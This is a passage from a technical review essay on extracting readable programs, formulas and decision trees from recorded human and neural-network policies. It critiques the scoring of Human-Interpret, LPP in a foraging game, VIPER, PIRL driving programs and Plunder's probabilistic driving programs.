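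The word "sibling" may not describe what people had in mind. Someone who works around the screen, always moving to the nearest leaf, will also tend to open leaves in pairs. The vocabulary has a predicate for siblings but none for screen positions, so the method would describe this person in the same way as someone who was thinking about siblings. Shuffling the leaves' positions on the screen would help to distinguish the two explanations.

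### From people to model and from model to formula

Information can be lost when EM fits a model to people's actions, and again when AI-Interpret describes that model with a formula. The formula "Do not click" matches its model perfectly, so its poor fit to people's actions must come from the EM step.

The share of actions allowed also suggests what went wrong. Every round ends with one decision to stop, which is the only action that "Do not click" allows. If 46% of the actions in the cluster are decisions to stop, an average round contains about 2.2 actions, or 1.2 clicks. The cluster summarised as "No planning" therefore contains a fair amount of planning. The manual analysis found no planning in 13.2% of cases, compared with 22.6% for Human-Interpret, and some of the difference may be people who looked at one or two nodes and were satisfied. The measure also overstates how well the description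 fits, because someone who opens six nodes in every round would still agree with "Do not click" on one action in seven.

Random planning has the opposite problem. Its description, `True`, allows every action, so it allows 100% of people's actions. Its relative likelihood is 100% for the same reason, as Skirzyński and colleagues acknowledge. Yet it matches its fitted model only 53% of the time, the worst figure in the table. Since `True` allows everything the model does, one of the two proportions averaged here must be 100%, so the other is about 6%. That second proportion is how often the action agrees with the fitted model when a person clicks at random. It is roughly what one would expect if the model had a single most likely action among the dozen or so available.

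So the fitted model was not random, at least after simplification. Perhaps the people in this cluster clicked almost at random, and the simplification turned a tiny preference in the softmax policy into a strict rule. Or perhaps they followed a rule that the vocabulary can't express, and AI-Interpret defaulted to a formula that allows everything. The scores fit both explanations, but the method counts the result as a successful rediscovery of random planning.

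The averages that Skirzyński and colleagues report hide these differences. With larger clusters weighted more heavily, the descriptions match the fitted models 86% of the time and have a relative likelihood of 66%. These averages presumably include clusters outside the final five. For only the five strategies in the table, weighted by frequency, the figures are 92% and 60%. Most of the loss for these five therefore seems to occur before the search for a formula. A better search would not help much unless the clusters also improved.

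AI-Interpret also dropped a third of the simulated actions, but the corresponding human actions still count towards the strategies' frequencies. Skirzyński and colleagues estimate that the method completely disregarded at most about 30% of people's actions, based on an average relative likelihood of 70%. However, relative likelihood is a ratio of probabilities, not a share of actions. A more direct measure is the share of actions that the descriptions allow. Weighted by frequency, this is 75% for the five strategies, so the descriptions forbid about a quarter of what people in those clusters did.

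The descriptions can also be compared by how much more probable they make people's actions than random choice does. This measure doesn't reward vagueness, because a description that allows any action scores only 1. Human-Interpret's descriptions score 2.99 and the manual strategies score 3.93. The comparison favours the manual analysis, since its 79 strategies can fit the same data more closely than Human-Interpret's 5. Testing both on people whose clicks neither analysis had used would show how much of the advantage is real.

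### What the scores count

Over the 21 runs, Human-Interpret found 21 different strategies. Ten of them matched strategies from the manual analysis, and Skirzyński and colleagues treated the other 11 as noise. The rule of seven runs out of ten then produced this result:

| | In the manual analysis | Not in the manual analysis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not reported | 6 | 10 | 16 |
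| Total | 10 | 11 | 21 |

*Precision*, the share of reported strategies that are correct, is 4/5, or 80%. *Recall*, the share of correct strategies that the method reports, is 4/10, or 40%. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.53. *Accuracy* counts the correct strategies the method reported and the noise it left out, so it is (4 + 10)/21, or 67%.

The preprint swaps precision and recall in its table of scores, and its discussion claims a recall of 80%. The text next to that table and the table in the journal version have them the right way round. The preprint's appendix also marks 11 of the 21 strategies as confirmed instead of 10. With 11, recall would be 36% and accuracy 62%.

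The 40% recall is a share of the ten correct strategies, which include only those that Human-Interpret found in at least one run. Four out of all 79 manual strategies would be 5%. Accuracy also looks less impressive when compared with a method that reports nothing, which would score 52% by correctly leaving out all 11 noisy strategies.

The number of rediscovered strategies somewhat understates how well Human-Interpret did, because many of the 79 are rare. According to the manual analysis, the four it rediscovered account for 51.3% of people's planning. The leaves-first strategy accounts for 36.6%, and the other three for 13.2%, 1.2% and 0.36%. The method also found two of the three strategies that Jain and colleagues identified as the most important and frequent. Skirzyński and colleagues report a "success rate" of 81%, which is the proportion of click sequences that the method described.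 This is the sum of the five frequencies in the table, so it includes the strategy they consider noise and all the people in the "Do not click" cluster who clicked.

More fundamentally, if Human-Interpret found a real strategy that Jain and colleagues had overlooked, it would count as noise in this test and lower the score. Yet finding overlooked strategies is one of the main advantages that Skirzyński and colleagues claim for the method. One way to test that claim would be to use a new description to predict how people will behave in a changed task, and then run the experiment.

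The case that the automatic analysis saves time is stronger. It took about 20 days, compared with 120 by hand. The researchers spent about two weeks studying the problem and creating the vocabulary, five days running the code, and one day examining the output. The code ran quickly partly because they had a computing cluster that could run all 420 jobs in parallel, one for each combination of the 21 runs and 20 numbers of clusters. The results are also much coarser, and the manual analysis produced more strategies per day. But Skirzyński and colleagues expect that running the code with up to 80 clusters would take only about four times as long, and they could apply the same vocabulary to further data from this kind of task with little extra work.

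### When the vocabulary lacks a word

Human-Interpret missed one important strategy, which is to stop after two leaves in a row show a 24. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a predicate for the second-highest reward. Some predicates come close, such as one that tests whether the last node showed a positive value and another that tests whether a person can expect at least 15 points by stopping now. But both are already true after a single 24, so a formula that used either as its stopping rule would stop too early.

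Adding the missing predicate might not have been enough. AI-Interpret works only from rollouts of the fitted model, and none of the model's 19 features records whether the last two clicks both showed a 24, so the softmax policy would have had trouble reproducing the strategy. In the earlier example, the person who opened two leaves, saw 24 both times and stopped was following this rule, yet their actions looked random. With a high enough error rate for "Do not click", someone following a clear rule like this could be mistaken for someone who doesn't plan.

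The noisy strategy, which opens all the leaves in sibling pairs, has no rule for stopping early. Skirzyński and colleagues say this is because AI-Interpret removed the relevant data. Since this happened in most runs, they conclude that the vocabulary could not describe the removed behaviour. However, the vocabulary can describe stopping at a 48, because the more common sibling strategy includes that rule. If they are right, people in this cluster must have stopped for some other reason. The stopping may instead have disappeared earlier, when Human-Interpret kept only the highest-scoring actions, as in the example of the softmax policy that sometimes gives up early. Comparing rollouts of the softmax policy before and after simplification would show whether it did.

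Skirzyński and colleagues propose to improve the vocabulary by repeatedly adding predicates, comparing the new results with the manual analysis, and identifying what is still missing. This should work for the Mouselab-MDP task, where the manual analysis produced a list of 79 strategies. A new task would have no such list, and the method is supposed to save researchers the work of producing one. A researcher could instead read by hand the rounds that no description fits well and look for a pattern, which would be much quicker than reading all 5,400. For this to work, the method would have to report its undescribed clusters instead of discarding every set that contains one.

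### Whether people understand the descriptions

In their abstract, Skirzyński and colleagues claim that the automatic descriptions are about as understandable as ones written by people. They didn't test this with readers, but support it with the table of descriptions, which they judge to be clear. Earlier experiments tested Skirzyński and colleagues' flowcharts and Becker and colleagues' step-by-step instructions, but those studies used different texts and measured whether people could follow advice, whereas a psychologist reading Human-Interpret's output needs to work out what the people in a cluster did and how they differed from people in other clusters.

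Researchers could easily test this by giving some readers the automatic text and others a description written by hand, then showing them all a half-finished round and asking which nodes the person might open next. Comparing the answers with the formula would show whether readers understood the text, and comparing them with the recorded clicks would show whether understanding it helped them predict what people do.

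Such a test would probably have caught a mistake in the main results table. According to the hand-written summary of the noisy strategy, the person explores all the final outcomes, sibling by sibling. In the English description next to it, the person clicks on an unobserved leaf and then keeps clicking on unobserved leaves as long as the last node was their sibling. Each leaf has only one sibling, so anyone who followed this description would open two leaves and stop. The appendix includes the missing instruction to go back to step 1. It also lists the two-step text from the main table under a different strategy, summarised as "Click 2 sibling final outcomes".

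## Describing the policies of neural networks

A neural network is in one way easier to study than a person, because a researcher can put a trained network into any state and see what it does. The 180 people in the planning study produced only a fixed set of clicks. The simplest methods don't use this advantage, and instead record the network playing and search for a formula that fits the recording. *Imitation Learning of Logical Program Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2022) does this for a game with several agents, using LPP, the formula search that found the winning tactic in Nim.

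### Two agents collecting fruit

The game, Level-based Foraging, takes place on a grid. Every agent and every fruit has a level. An agent can move one cell in any of four directions or try to pick up a fruit next to it. It succeeds if its level is at least as high as the fruit's. If the fruit's level is higher, several agents have to pick it up together, and they share the reward.

Eberhardinger and colleagues trained the two agents by Q-learning on a 5×5 grid with two fruits, and recorded the trained networks playing. Their DSL builds each predicate from an action and a condition. For example, `action_is_east(fruit_is_east)` is true if the agent moves east and there is fruit to the east. Other conditions test what a nearby cell contains, whether the agent can carry out the action, and whether it can pick up a fruit.

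They made two changes to LPP. One was to use only actions that take the agent further from the fruit as negative examples, instead of every action the expert didn't take, because two different moves often bring the agent equally close.

They also replaced the likelihood. Leaving out a constant, the score of a formula is:

score = 0.1 × log(prior) + log(average reward over 100 games)

The method still uses the recorded moves to train the decision trees that generate formulas, but it no longer uses agreement with those moves to choose among the formulas. Given two equally simple formulas, it would choose one that played better than the network over one that copied the network exactly.

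The new score also changes the penalty for an extra predicate. Under the grammar, `action_is_load(fruit_is_west)` has a prior of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.2, or about 1/150, so adding it raises the score only if the average reward rises by about 65%. Recording more moves doesn't help to offset the penalty, unlike in the original LPP. The penalty may have had little effect in practice, because it wasn't used in the last step, when the researchers drew 100 random groups of 25 formulas and kept the group that had the highest reward for each agent.

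Fifty demonstrations gave the best results, and 15 worked almost as well. With too many demonstrations, the search found no program. Plain LPP failed on the optimal planner in the same way.

### Reading one rule

Eberhardinger and colleagues print the part of a formula that made an agent pick up a fruit, which the game calls "loading". Slightly simplified, it is:

`action_is_load(cell_is_value(AGENT))`
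`AND not action_is_east(fruit_is_east)`
`AND not action_is_west(fruit_is_west)`
`AND not action_is_south(fruit_is_south)`
`AND not action_is_load(fruit_is_west)`
`AND not action_is_load(fruit_is_east)`

As they point out, the three tests for moving east, west and south are unnecessary, because an agent that is loading isn't moving. The first line also checks that the agent's own cell contains an agent, which is always true. Without these checks, the rule is to load if there is no fruit to the west or east.

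This rule is short enough to check against the rules of the game, and it looks wrong. It accepts loading when the only fruit left is three cells to the north, out of reach, and rejects loading when a fruit is directly to the east. The DSL has a predicate for whether the agent can pick up a fruit, but the rule doesn't use it. The choice of negative examples may explain why. Loading never takes an agent further from a fruit, so the tree learner had no examples of loading at the wrong time.

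Another AND in the same formula may cover the fruit to the east, but the researchers printed only part of the formula because the rest was too long. The agent also follows the vote of 25 formulas, so an apparent fault in this rule may not be a fault in the agent.

### Larger grids and more agents

The researchers then ran the programs and the network on larger grids without retraining them. The table gives the average reward over 100 games. Collecting all the fruit earns a reward of 1 under the game's usual scoring.

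| Grid | Fruits | Program | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5×5 (training) | 2 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 8×8 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 10×10 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 12×12 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 14×14 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 16×16 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 18×18 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

On the training grid, the program earns about a sixth less than the network. It earns much more on every other grid, but this comparison unfairly favours the program because the network's input has a fixed size. On larger grids, the network received only a 5×5 window, which covers 25 of the 324 cells on the largest grid, while the program's `fruit_is_east` test works at any distance. Training a network on the same direction tests would make the comparison fairer.

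With three agents, the program's reward on the 5×5 grid fell to 0.59, and with six it rose to 0.91. A few extra agents probably get in each other's way, but a larger group can pick up high-level fruits more easily. When all agents used the same program, the results were worse on every grid. Eberhardinger and colleagues think the agents blocked each other more often because the DSL cannot express walking around an obstacle.

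They do not report how often the program and the network choose the same action. The program is a policy learned from the network, but without that figure we cannot tell how well it describes the network.

### Why recordings of the expert are not enough

Some of the lost reward may come from the recordings themselves. The network played well, so its games contain few examples of getting out of trouble. Suppose a program makes a mistake in 1% of the states that the expert visits. If it could recover at once, it would be off course for about one step in 100. If it never recovers, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at some point in 100 steps, and it will spend an average of 37 of those steps off course. While off course, it meets states that are missing from the recordings, so it's likely to make more mistakes. This problem is usually called *drift*.

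The standard remedy is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The imitator plays, the researcher records the states it reaches, and the expert labels each one with the action it would have taken. The researcher adds these labelled states to the training data and repeats the process. Labelling is tedious for human experts, but a network can label thousands of states in seconds.

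In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 small policies from larger networks and compared the two approaches. Policies trained by DAgger earned more reward than those trained only on states the expert visited, both in simple control tasks and with simulated robots.

Eberhardinger and colleagues used only the network's own games. Their reward-based score tests each program in the states that the program reaches, so it penalises drift, but it provides no information about what the network would do in those states.

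### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a second idea to DAgger, which is that some mistakes matter more than others. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Record the network playing.
2. Train a decision tree on the recorded states and actions, sampling the important states more often.
3. Let the tree play, and ask the network what it would have done in each state the tree reaches.
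4. Add the answers to the data and train a new tree.
5. After many rounds, return the tree that performs best in a test.

The weight of a state is the difference between the value of the network's policy there and the value of the worst action:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

In the video game Pong, the paddle's position hardly matters while the ball is flying away, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses a point. If the difference in value between the best and worst moves is 0.01 in the first state and 1 in the second, VIPER samples the second state 100 times as often.

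Bastani and colleagues prove that choosing the policy that disagrees least often with the best policy can select the wrong one. In one version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. It receives a reward of 30 for taking a side door just before the left end, or 29.5 for reaching the right end. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A policy that always walks left differs from it in only one state, but misses the door and receives no reward. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere and receives 29.5.

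The weighting made the trees much smaller. The table gives the number of nodes in the smallest tree that reached each score in Pong, where 21 is perfect.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The last point takes six times as many nodes, which makes the tree harder to read. Bastani and colleagues cared more about proving properties of the trees than about reading them. Their weighting suits that purpose, but it can leave out network behaviour that doesn't affect the score.

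### Programs that drive a car

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used a network to guide a search for programs that drive a car in a racing simulator. A human-written *sketch* fixed the general form of the programs. Each had to switch between PID controllers, which are standard controllers that react to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error. The search tried short programs first and tuned their numbers to match the network's actions. After each round, the best program drove a lap, and the network supplied the action it would have taken at each point.

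With the notation simplified, one program for the accelerator is:

`target = 0.44 if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001, otherwise 0.40`
`accelerator = 3.97 × (target − RPM) + 0.01 × (sum of recent errors) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)`

`RPM` is the engine speed, and `TrackPos` is the car's distance from the middle of the road, from −1 to 1. The program uses only these two of the 29 sensors. The car aims for the higher speed only in a central strip that takes up 0.1% of the road's width, so it probably spends almost all its time aiming for 0.40. A reader could take the program to mean that the car drives faster in the middle and slower towards the edges, because the text doesn't show how often each branch runs.

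| Method | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, harder track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program without any "if" | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Search without a network to imitate | 2:07 | no program finished |
| Search using only the network's own laps | no program finished | no program finished |

The last row is strong evidence of drift. When the search could not query the network about the states the program reached, 12 hours of searching failed to find a program that completed a lap on either track.

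The program clearly drives differently from the network. It is 13% slower on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. It also steers much more smoothly, with a standard deviation of 0.13 instead of 0.60 on the easier track. Verma and colleagues call such programs readable "by construction" but did not test this with readers.

They also found that their programs could drive four unseen tracks, while the networks crashed on all four. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly, so they trained new networks with a smaller reward for speed. On the easier training track, 13 of 30 networks learned to finish a lap, and of those, 76% could also drive one unseen track and 69% the other. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 learned to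 finish, but all four could drive both unseen tracks. Slower driving therefore seems to explain much of the programs' advantage, although most of the networks trained with the smaller speed reward never learned to finish a lap.

Rajabpour and colleagues also tested grid worlds, where a simple network trained on grids no larger than 12×12 kept a perfect score on 100×100 grids in four of five tasks. Its only inputs were the neighbouring cells and its own last action. This is further reason to doubt that the foraging results show an advantage of formulas over networks, because a policy's inputs may matter more than whether it is written as a formula or a network.

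### What followed

Later work addressed some weaknesses of both methods. A simple program may be unable to express what the network does, so *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained the network to stay close to what a program could express. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) made the same criticism of VIPER, whose trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the expert well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAgger's, don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

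*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents, and *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) found short programs that swung up a pendulum almost as well as the original policy. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) had a language model write policies as code, so there was no separate network to imitate and describe.

### Performance, size and readability

Kohler and colleagues compared four kinds of policy: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and very small neural networks. A small network offered the best balance in a moon-landing task, and a tree offered the best balance in Pong. None of the four reached the threshold for solving the Atari game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs.

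The researchers estimated readability using two proxies, the time a computer needs to choose an action for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the size of the program for the effort of reading all of it. These efforts can differ widely. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, a person needs only ten tests to reach an action, but reading the whole tree would take hours. To make the measurements comparable, the researchers first rewrote every policy as plain Python without loops or array operations.

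One policy they print shows what both measures miss. In the MountainCar task, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The policy calculates three scores from the position x and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest:

push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy is small and fast, and anyone with a calculator can work out its next action, but its strategy only becomes clear after some algebra. At the bottom of the valley, where x is about −0.52, the policy pushes left if the car is rolling left faster than about 0.01, and otherwise it almost always pushes right. So it mostly pushes the car the way it is already going.

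Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. But this depends on the measure, and when readability is measured by size, small networks could be rated more readable than trees.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted networks for ten tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, using the distillation method of *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The average rewards for five of the tasks show how much the result depends on the task:

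| Task | Network | Tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | 500 | 488 |
| Moon landing, separate actions | 149 | 233 |
| Moon landing, continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

They then pruned the trees by removing rarely visited nodes and checking that the reward stayed high enough. In the continuous moon-landing task, a tree with 32 leaves still got a reward of 206, while one with 126 leaves got only 164. The standard deviations are around 90 and 150, so part of this difference may be luck.

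Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured agreement directly, which makes their results more useful for judging a description. Their trees chose the same action as the networks controlling simulated drones in 97.9% of held-out cases. The vocabulary again made a large difference, since agreement was 78.2% when the trees used only the raw observations, without features the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target.

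Even with 97.9% agreement, the trees would differ from the neural networks on about 21 of the 1,000 decisions that five drones make in a 200-step episode. The trees also have around 1,800 tests per drone, which is manageable for a computer checking them but far too many for a person to read.

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) takes interpretability to mean that a person can understand, explain and predict what a policy does. None of these comparisons measured whether people could do this. Ringer and Tokic leave studies with readers to future work, as does *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which presents readable programs for scheduling jobs.

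### Must a simple description be wrong?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that researchers should design models people can read, rather than explain unreadable ones afterwards. One of Rudin's objections is that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model's decisions could replace the model.

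"Must" is slightly too strong, because a large network can happen to compute a simple rule. But then the network is unnecessary, so her practical conclusion still holds.

Bastani and colleagues give a clear example of a tree that describes a network wrongly. In a simplified version of Pong, their network and a tree of 31 nodes both played perfectly in 50 test games. The researchers then used a program that checks logical formulas and found a case in which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The network did not have this fault, so anyone who took the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to it. It would be more dangerous if the tree lacked a fault that the network had, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the network had other faults.

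One reply to Rudin is to discard the network and use the tree as the policy. Her objection then no longer applies, and this is in effect what she recommends, with the network used only to train the tree. Bastani and colleagues corrected the fault by adding one test at the top of the tree, then proved that the new tree never loses the simplified game, provided that the ball keeps a minimum vertical speed.

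This reply works when the tree performs well enough and its inputs are available. The Pong tree takes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input, so another system, which may also be a network, has to extract these from the screen. The reply works badly for Ringer and Tokic's running robot, where the tree loses 44% of the reward. On a similar task, Bastani and colleagues' tree came within about 4% of their own network, but it had 9,757 nodes, so the description it gives is accurate but not readable.

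*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. The robot results don't refute this, because a better search might find a smaller or stronger tree. For now, though, someone who needs the extra performance has to keep the network.

Another reply is to keep the network and measure how far it departs from the description, most easily by sampling. If a program and a network agree in 3,000 independent test states, we can be 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than about 0.1% of such states. The test provides little information about unusual states, and its result no longer applies if the network starts working somewhere new. Sampling is good enough for predicting typical behaviour but not for ruling out a rare disaster.

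Farooq and Iqbal combine sampling with formal checks. They checked 18 properties on a model built from the trees, such as a collision probability below 1%, and 16 of them held. They then simulated the original networks and found that the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. Only the simulation is direct evidence about the networks, because the checks apply to the model. Even for the model, the guarantee is limited, because the model uses recorded flights to estimate how neighbouring drones behave. Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error from this at 1.68 percentage points for seven drones and say that the collision probability would still be well below 1%, but the error alone is larger than 1%.

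A proof that covers every state in some region would be much stronger, but it requires checking the network itself. Bastani and colleagues tested how far the inputs in Pong could change before the chosen action changed. Each test took less than 3 seconds for the tree. For a network, four tests took 12 to 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Verma and colleagues judged their driving network too large for the verification tools of the time.

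Where such a proof is possible, the program's guarantees carry over to the network. For example, if the network's steering always stays within 0.1 of the program's, then a steering limit proved for the program also holds for the network once the limit is raised by 0.1. This covers only a single action, so to guarantee a whole lap, one would also have to prove that the network never steers the car out of the region, because small differences in steering can add up until the car reaches a state that the first proof doesn't cover.

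## Recovering a program from noisy and unlabelled recordings

Most of the recordings so far came with the actions already labelled. A computer logged "opened this leaf" or "clicked this cell", and the algorithm only had to find the rule behind the choices. A recording of someone driving a car has no such labels. It shows the acceleration rising, wobbling and falling, but not when the driver decided to brake. In *Plunder*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues try to recover both the action under way at each moment and the program that chose it from this kind of signal.

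In the simplest task, a car drives in a straight line and has to stop at a stop sign. The driver can accelerate, hold the speed or brake. At every time step, Plunder receives the car's acceleration, speed, recommended top speed and distance to the sign.

### Guessing the actions and the program together

Plunder also needs an *observation model*, code that gives the signal each action should produce. AMRL, the robotics laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin that hosts the project, publishes the observation model for the stop sign. At each step of this model, accelerating raises the acceleration by one unit up to a maximum, braking lowers it by one unit down to a minimum, and holding the speed moves the acceleration one unit towards zero.

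Suppose the acceleration falls from 3 to 2, 1 and 0. Braking and holding the speed both predict these values. We can't tell which the driver chose until the next step, when the acceleration either stays at 0 for holding the speed or drops to −1 for braking. Real recordings are also noisy, so the values rarely match either prediction exactly.

If Plunder had the driver's program, it could make good guesses about the actions, and if it had the actions, it could search for the program. It has neither, so it alternates between the two by expectation-maximisation, the procedure that Human-Interpret used to sort rounds into clusters:

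1. Start with a trivial program, in which every possible switch from one action to another has a 10% chance at each time step.
2. Guess the actions with a *particle filter*, which keeps many candidate histories at once. At each time step, it extends every history by drawing the next action from the current program. It then weights the histories by how well they explain the recorded signal, copies the good ones and drops the poor ones.
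3. Search for a program that makes the guessed actions as probable as possible, mainly among small variations on the current program.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program is accurate enough. This took fewer than ten rounds in every task.

The guesses depend heavily on the current program. In a made-up example, a car is holding its speed with an acceleration of 0, and the next recorded value is −0.6. The expected value is 0 if the driver keeps holding the speed and −1 if the driver brakes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the recorded value is about 1.5 times as probable under braking. Leaving aside the option of accelerating, the probability that the driver is braking is 14% if the program gives braking a 10% chance at this point, and 94% if the program gives it a 91% chance.

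Because the program helped to produce the guessed actions, they are not independent evidence for it. The loop may therefore settle on a wrong program and wrong guesses that are consistent with each other. To reduce this risk, the researchers run the search from several random starting points and also try simple conditions that don't resemble the current ones.

### Braking at about the right distance

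AMRL prints a program that Plunder learned for the stop sign. With the names spelled out and the numbers rounded, it is:

`if accelerating and flip(L(speed − top_speed; −0.46, 1.39)): hold speed`
`if accelerating and flip(L(distance_to_sign − stopping_distance; −6.93, −2.61)): brake`
`if holding speed and flip(L(stopping_distance − distance_to_sign; −2.83, 0.81)): brake`
`otherwise: continue the current action`

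Here `flip(p)` is true with probability p, and the stopping distance is how far the car would travel under full braking. L is a logistic curve, which rises or falls smoothly between 0 and 1. The form that fits the published programs is:

L(x; x₀, k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

The probability is 50% when x equals x₀, and k sets how sharply it changes around that point. If k is negative, the probability falls as x rises.

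Take a car that is holding its speed and needs 20 units of distance to stop. If the sign is 25 units away, x is 20 − 25 = −5, and the third line gives:

P(brake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.81 × (−5 + 2.83))) ≈ 0.15

If the sign is 20 units away, x is 0 and the probability is about 0.91. The probability passes 0.5 at 22.83 units, a little before the last point at which full braking would be enough. This margin is sensible because the brakes in the observation model take several steps to reach full force.

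The program makes this choice at every time step, so the chance that the car has started to brake accumulates as it approaches. If the car covers one unit per step, there is a 71% chance that it has started to brake by 23 units, although the chance at any single step has not yet reached 50%. If it covered a tenth of a unit per step, half of such cars would be braking by about 26 units. The typical braking point therefore depends on the length of a step, and in both cases it is farther away than 22.83 units.

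A fixed threshold would be easier to read, but people don't brake at exactly the same distance every time. A program that always braked at 23 units would assign zero probability to braking at 24. The fixed error rate in Logical Program Policies would also avoid this, but the logistic curve is more informative because it makes braking at 24 units unsurprising and braking at 60 almost impossible.

However, the curve doesn't show where the variation comes from. Suppose drivers brake at a precise distance in dry weather and at a longer one in the rain. If the researchers left rain out of the program's vocabulary, the best fit is a flatter curve, which makes the drivers look careless when the variation comes from the missing variable.

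A reader can also find a fault in the program without running it. The second line, which covers a car still accelerating as it nears the sign, has a threshold of −6.93. Braking therefore becomes likely only once the stopping distance exceeds the remaining distance by about 7 units, which is too late. A car that starts close to the sign and never gets near its top speed would overshoot. The recordings probably contained few such cases, so they barely constrained this line.

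### Results in driving and robot-arm tasks

Xin and colleagues tested Plunder on three driving tasks and two with a simulated robot arm, using five or ten training recordings for each. They generated these recordings with a hand-written program and added noise. For two of the driving tasks, they also recorded people steering with joysticks. In the table, a program's size is the number of operations, variables and constants in it, and a *transition* is a rule for switching from one action to another.

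| Task | Goal | Transitions | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop Sign | Stop near the sign | 3 | 25 |
| Pass Traffic | Keep up a minimum speed in a valid lane | 10 | 96 |
| Pass Traffic, human drivers | Same | 12 | 196 |
| Merge | Cross from the leftmost to the rightmost lane | 6 | 46 |
| Merge, human drivers | Same | 8 | 98 |
| Pick and Place | Put a cube at a target position | 1 | 22 |
| Stack | Stack two cubes in the right order | 9 | 55 |

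In both driving tasks with human recordings, the program is about twice as long as the one learned from artificial recordings. The stop-sign program is a good example for a paper because a person can read it in a minute, but it is one of the shortest programs, and the longest were learned from human recordings.

On test recordings, the learned programs chose the right action 95% of the time on average across the five tasks, 19% better than the next best method. The hand-written program would score only about 98%, because some of its choices are random. The learned programs completed their tasks in 90% of runs.

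A second measure is the probability each method assigns to the recorded signals. The table gives the average log-likelihood over the five tasks, where higher is better.

| Method | How it works | Log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written program | Produced the recordings | −0.20 |
| Plunder | Alternates between guessing actions and searching for a program | −0.33 |
| BC+ | Trains a network to choose actions, given their labels and the observation model | −0.93 |
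| OneShot | Guesses the actions once, then searches once | −1.22 |
| LDIPS | Searches for a program without probabilities | −1.54 |
| BC | Trains a network to predict the next signal | −1.62 |
| Behavior Transformers | Trains a larger network on sequences of signals | −2.05 |
| Greedy | Labels each step with the best-matching action, then searches | −2.45 |
| GAIfO | Trains a network until its behaviour is hard to tell from the recordings | −2.64 |

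The comparison between Plunder and OneShot is good evidence that the loop helps, since both use the particle filter and search for probabilistic programs. Greedy did badly because it treats each random fluctuation in the signal as a change of action.

The evidence for probabilistic conditions is weaker. Xin and colleagues attribute LDIPS's poor results to its lack of probabilities, but LDIPS worked from OneShot's guesses, so the fair comparison is with OneShot. LDIPS did worse than OneShot in three tasks and better in Merge and Stack. The tasks also favour Plunder, because the recordings came from a probabilistic program that chose among the same named actions. Plunder's lead in completed tasks was larger on recordings of people, which are a harder test.

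To test robustness, the researchers added increasing amounts of random error to the controls in Merge. Every method got worse, but Plunder stayed ahead at every noise level. The test covers imprecise control, but not drivers who change their minds or follow different rules on different days.

### Whether a person can read and repair the program

The case for writing a policy as a program is that people can understand and correct it. Xin and colleagues claim that their programs "intuitively reflect uncertainties commonly found in human demonstrations", but they didn't test this with readers. They also call the programs easy to refine, but don't report anyone repairing one.

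To make the car brake 5 units earlier at a steady speed, a person could change −2.83 in the third line to −7.83, which shifts the whole curve by 5 units. A neural network has no single number that does this. Changing the third line wouldn't affect a car that is still accelerating, because the second line has its own threshold. Someone who tested the car only at a steady speed would miss this and think the repair had worked.

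Longer conditions are harder to read correctly. In Pass Traffic, Plunder learned this rule for moving from the "faster" action to a lane change on the left:

`flip(L(own_car − front_car; −30.62, 1.78))`
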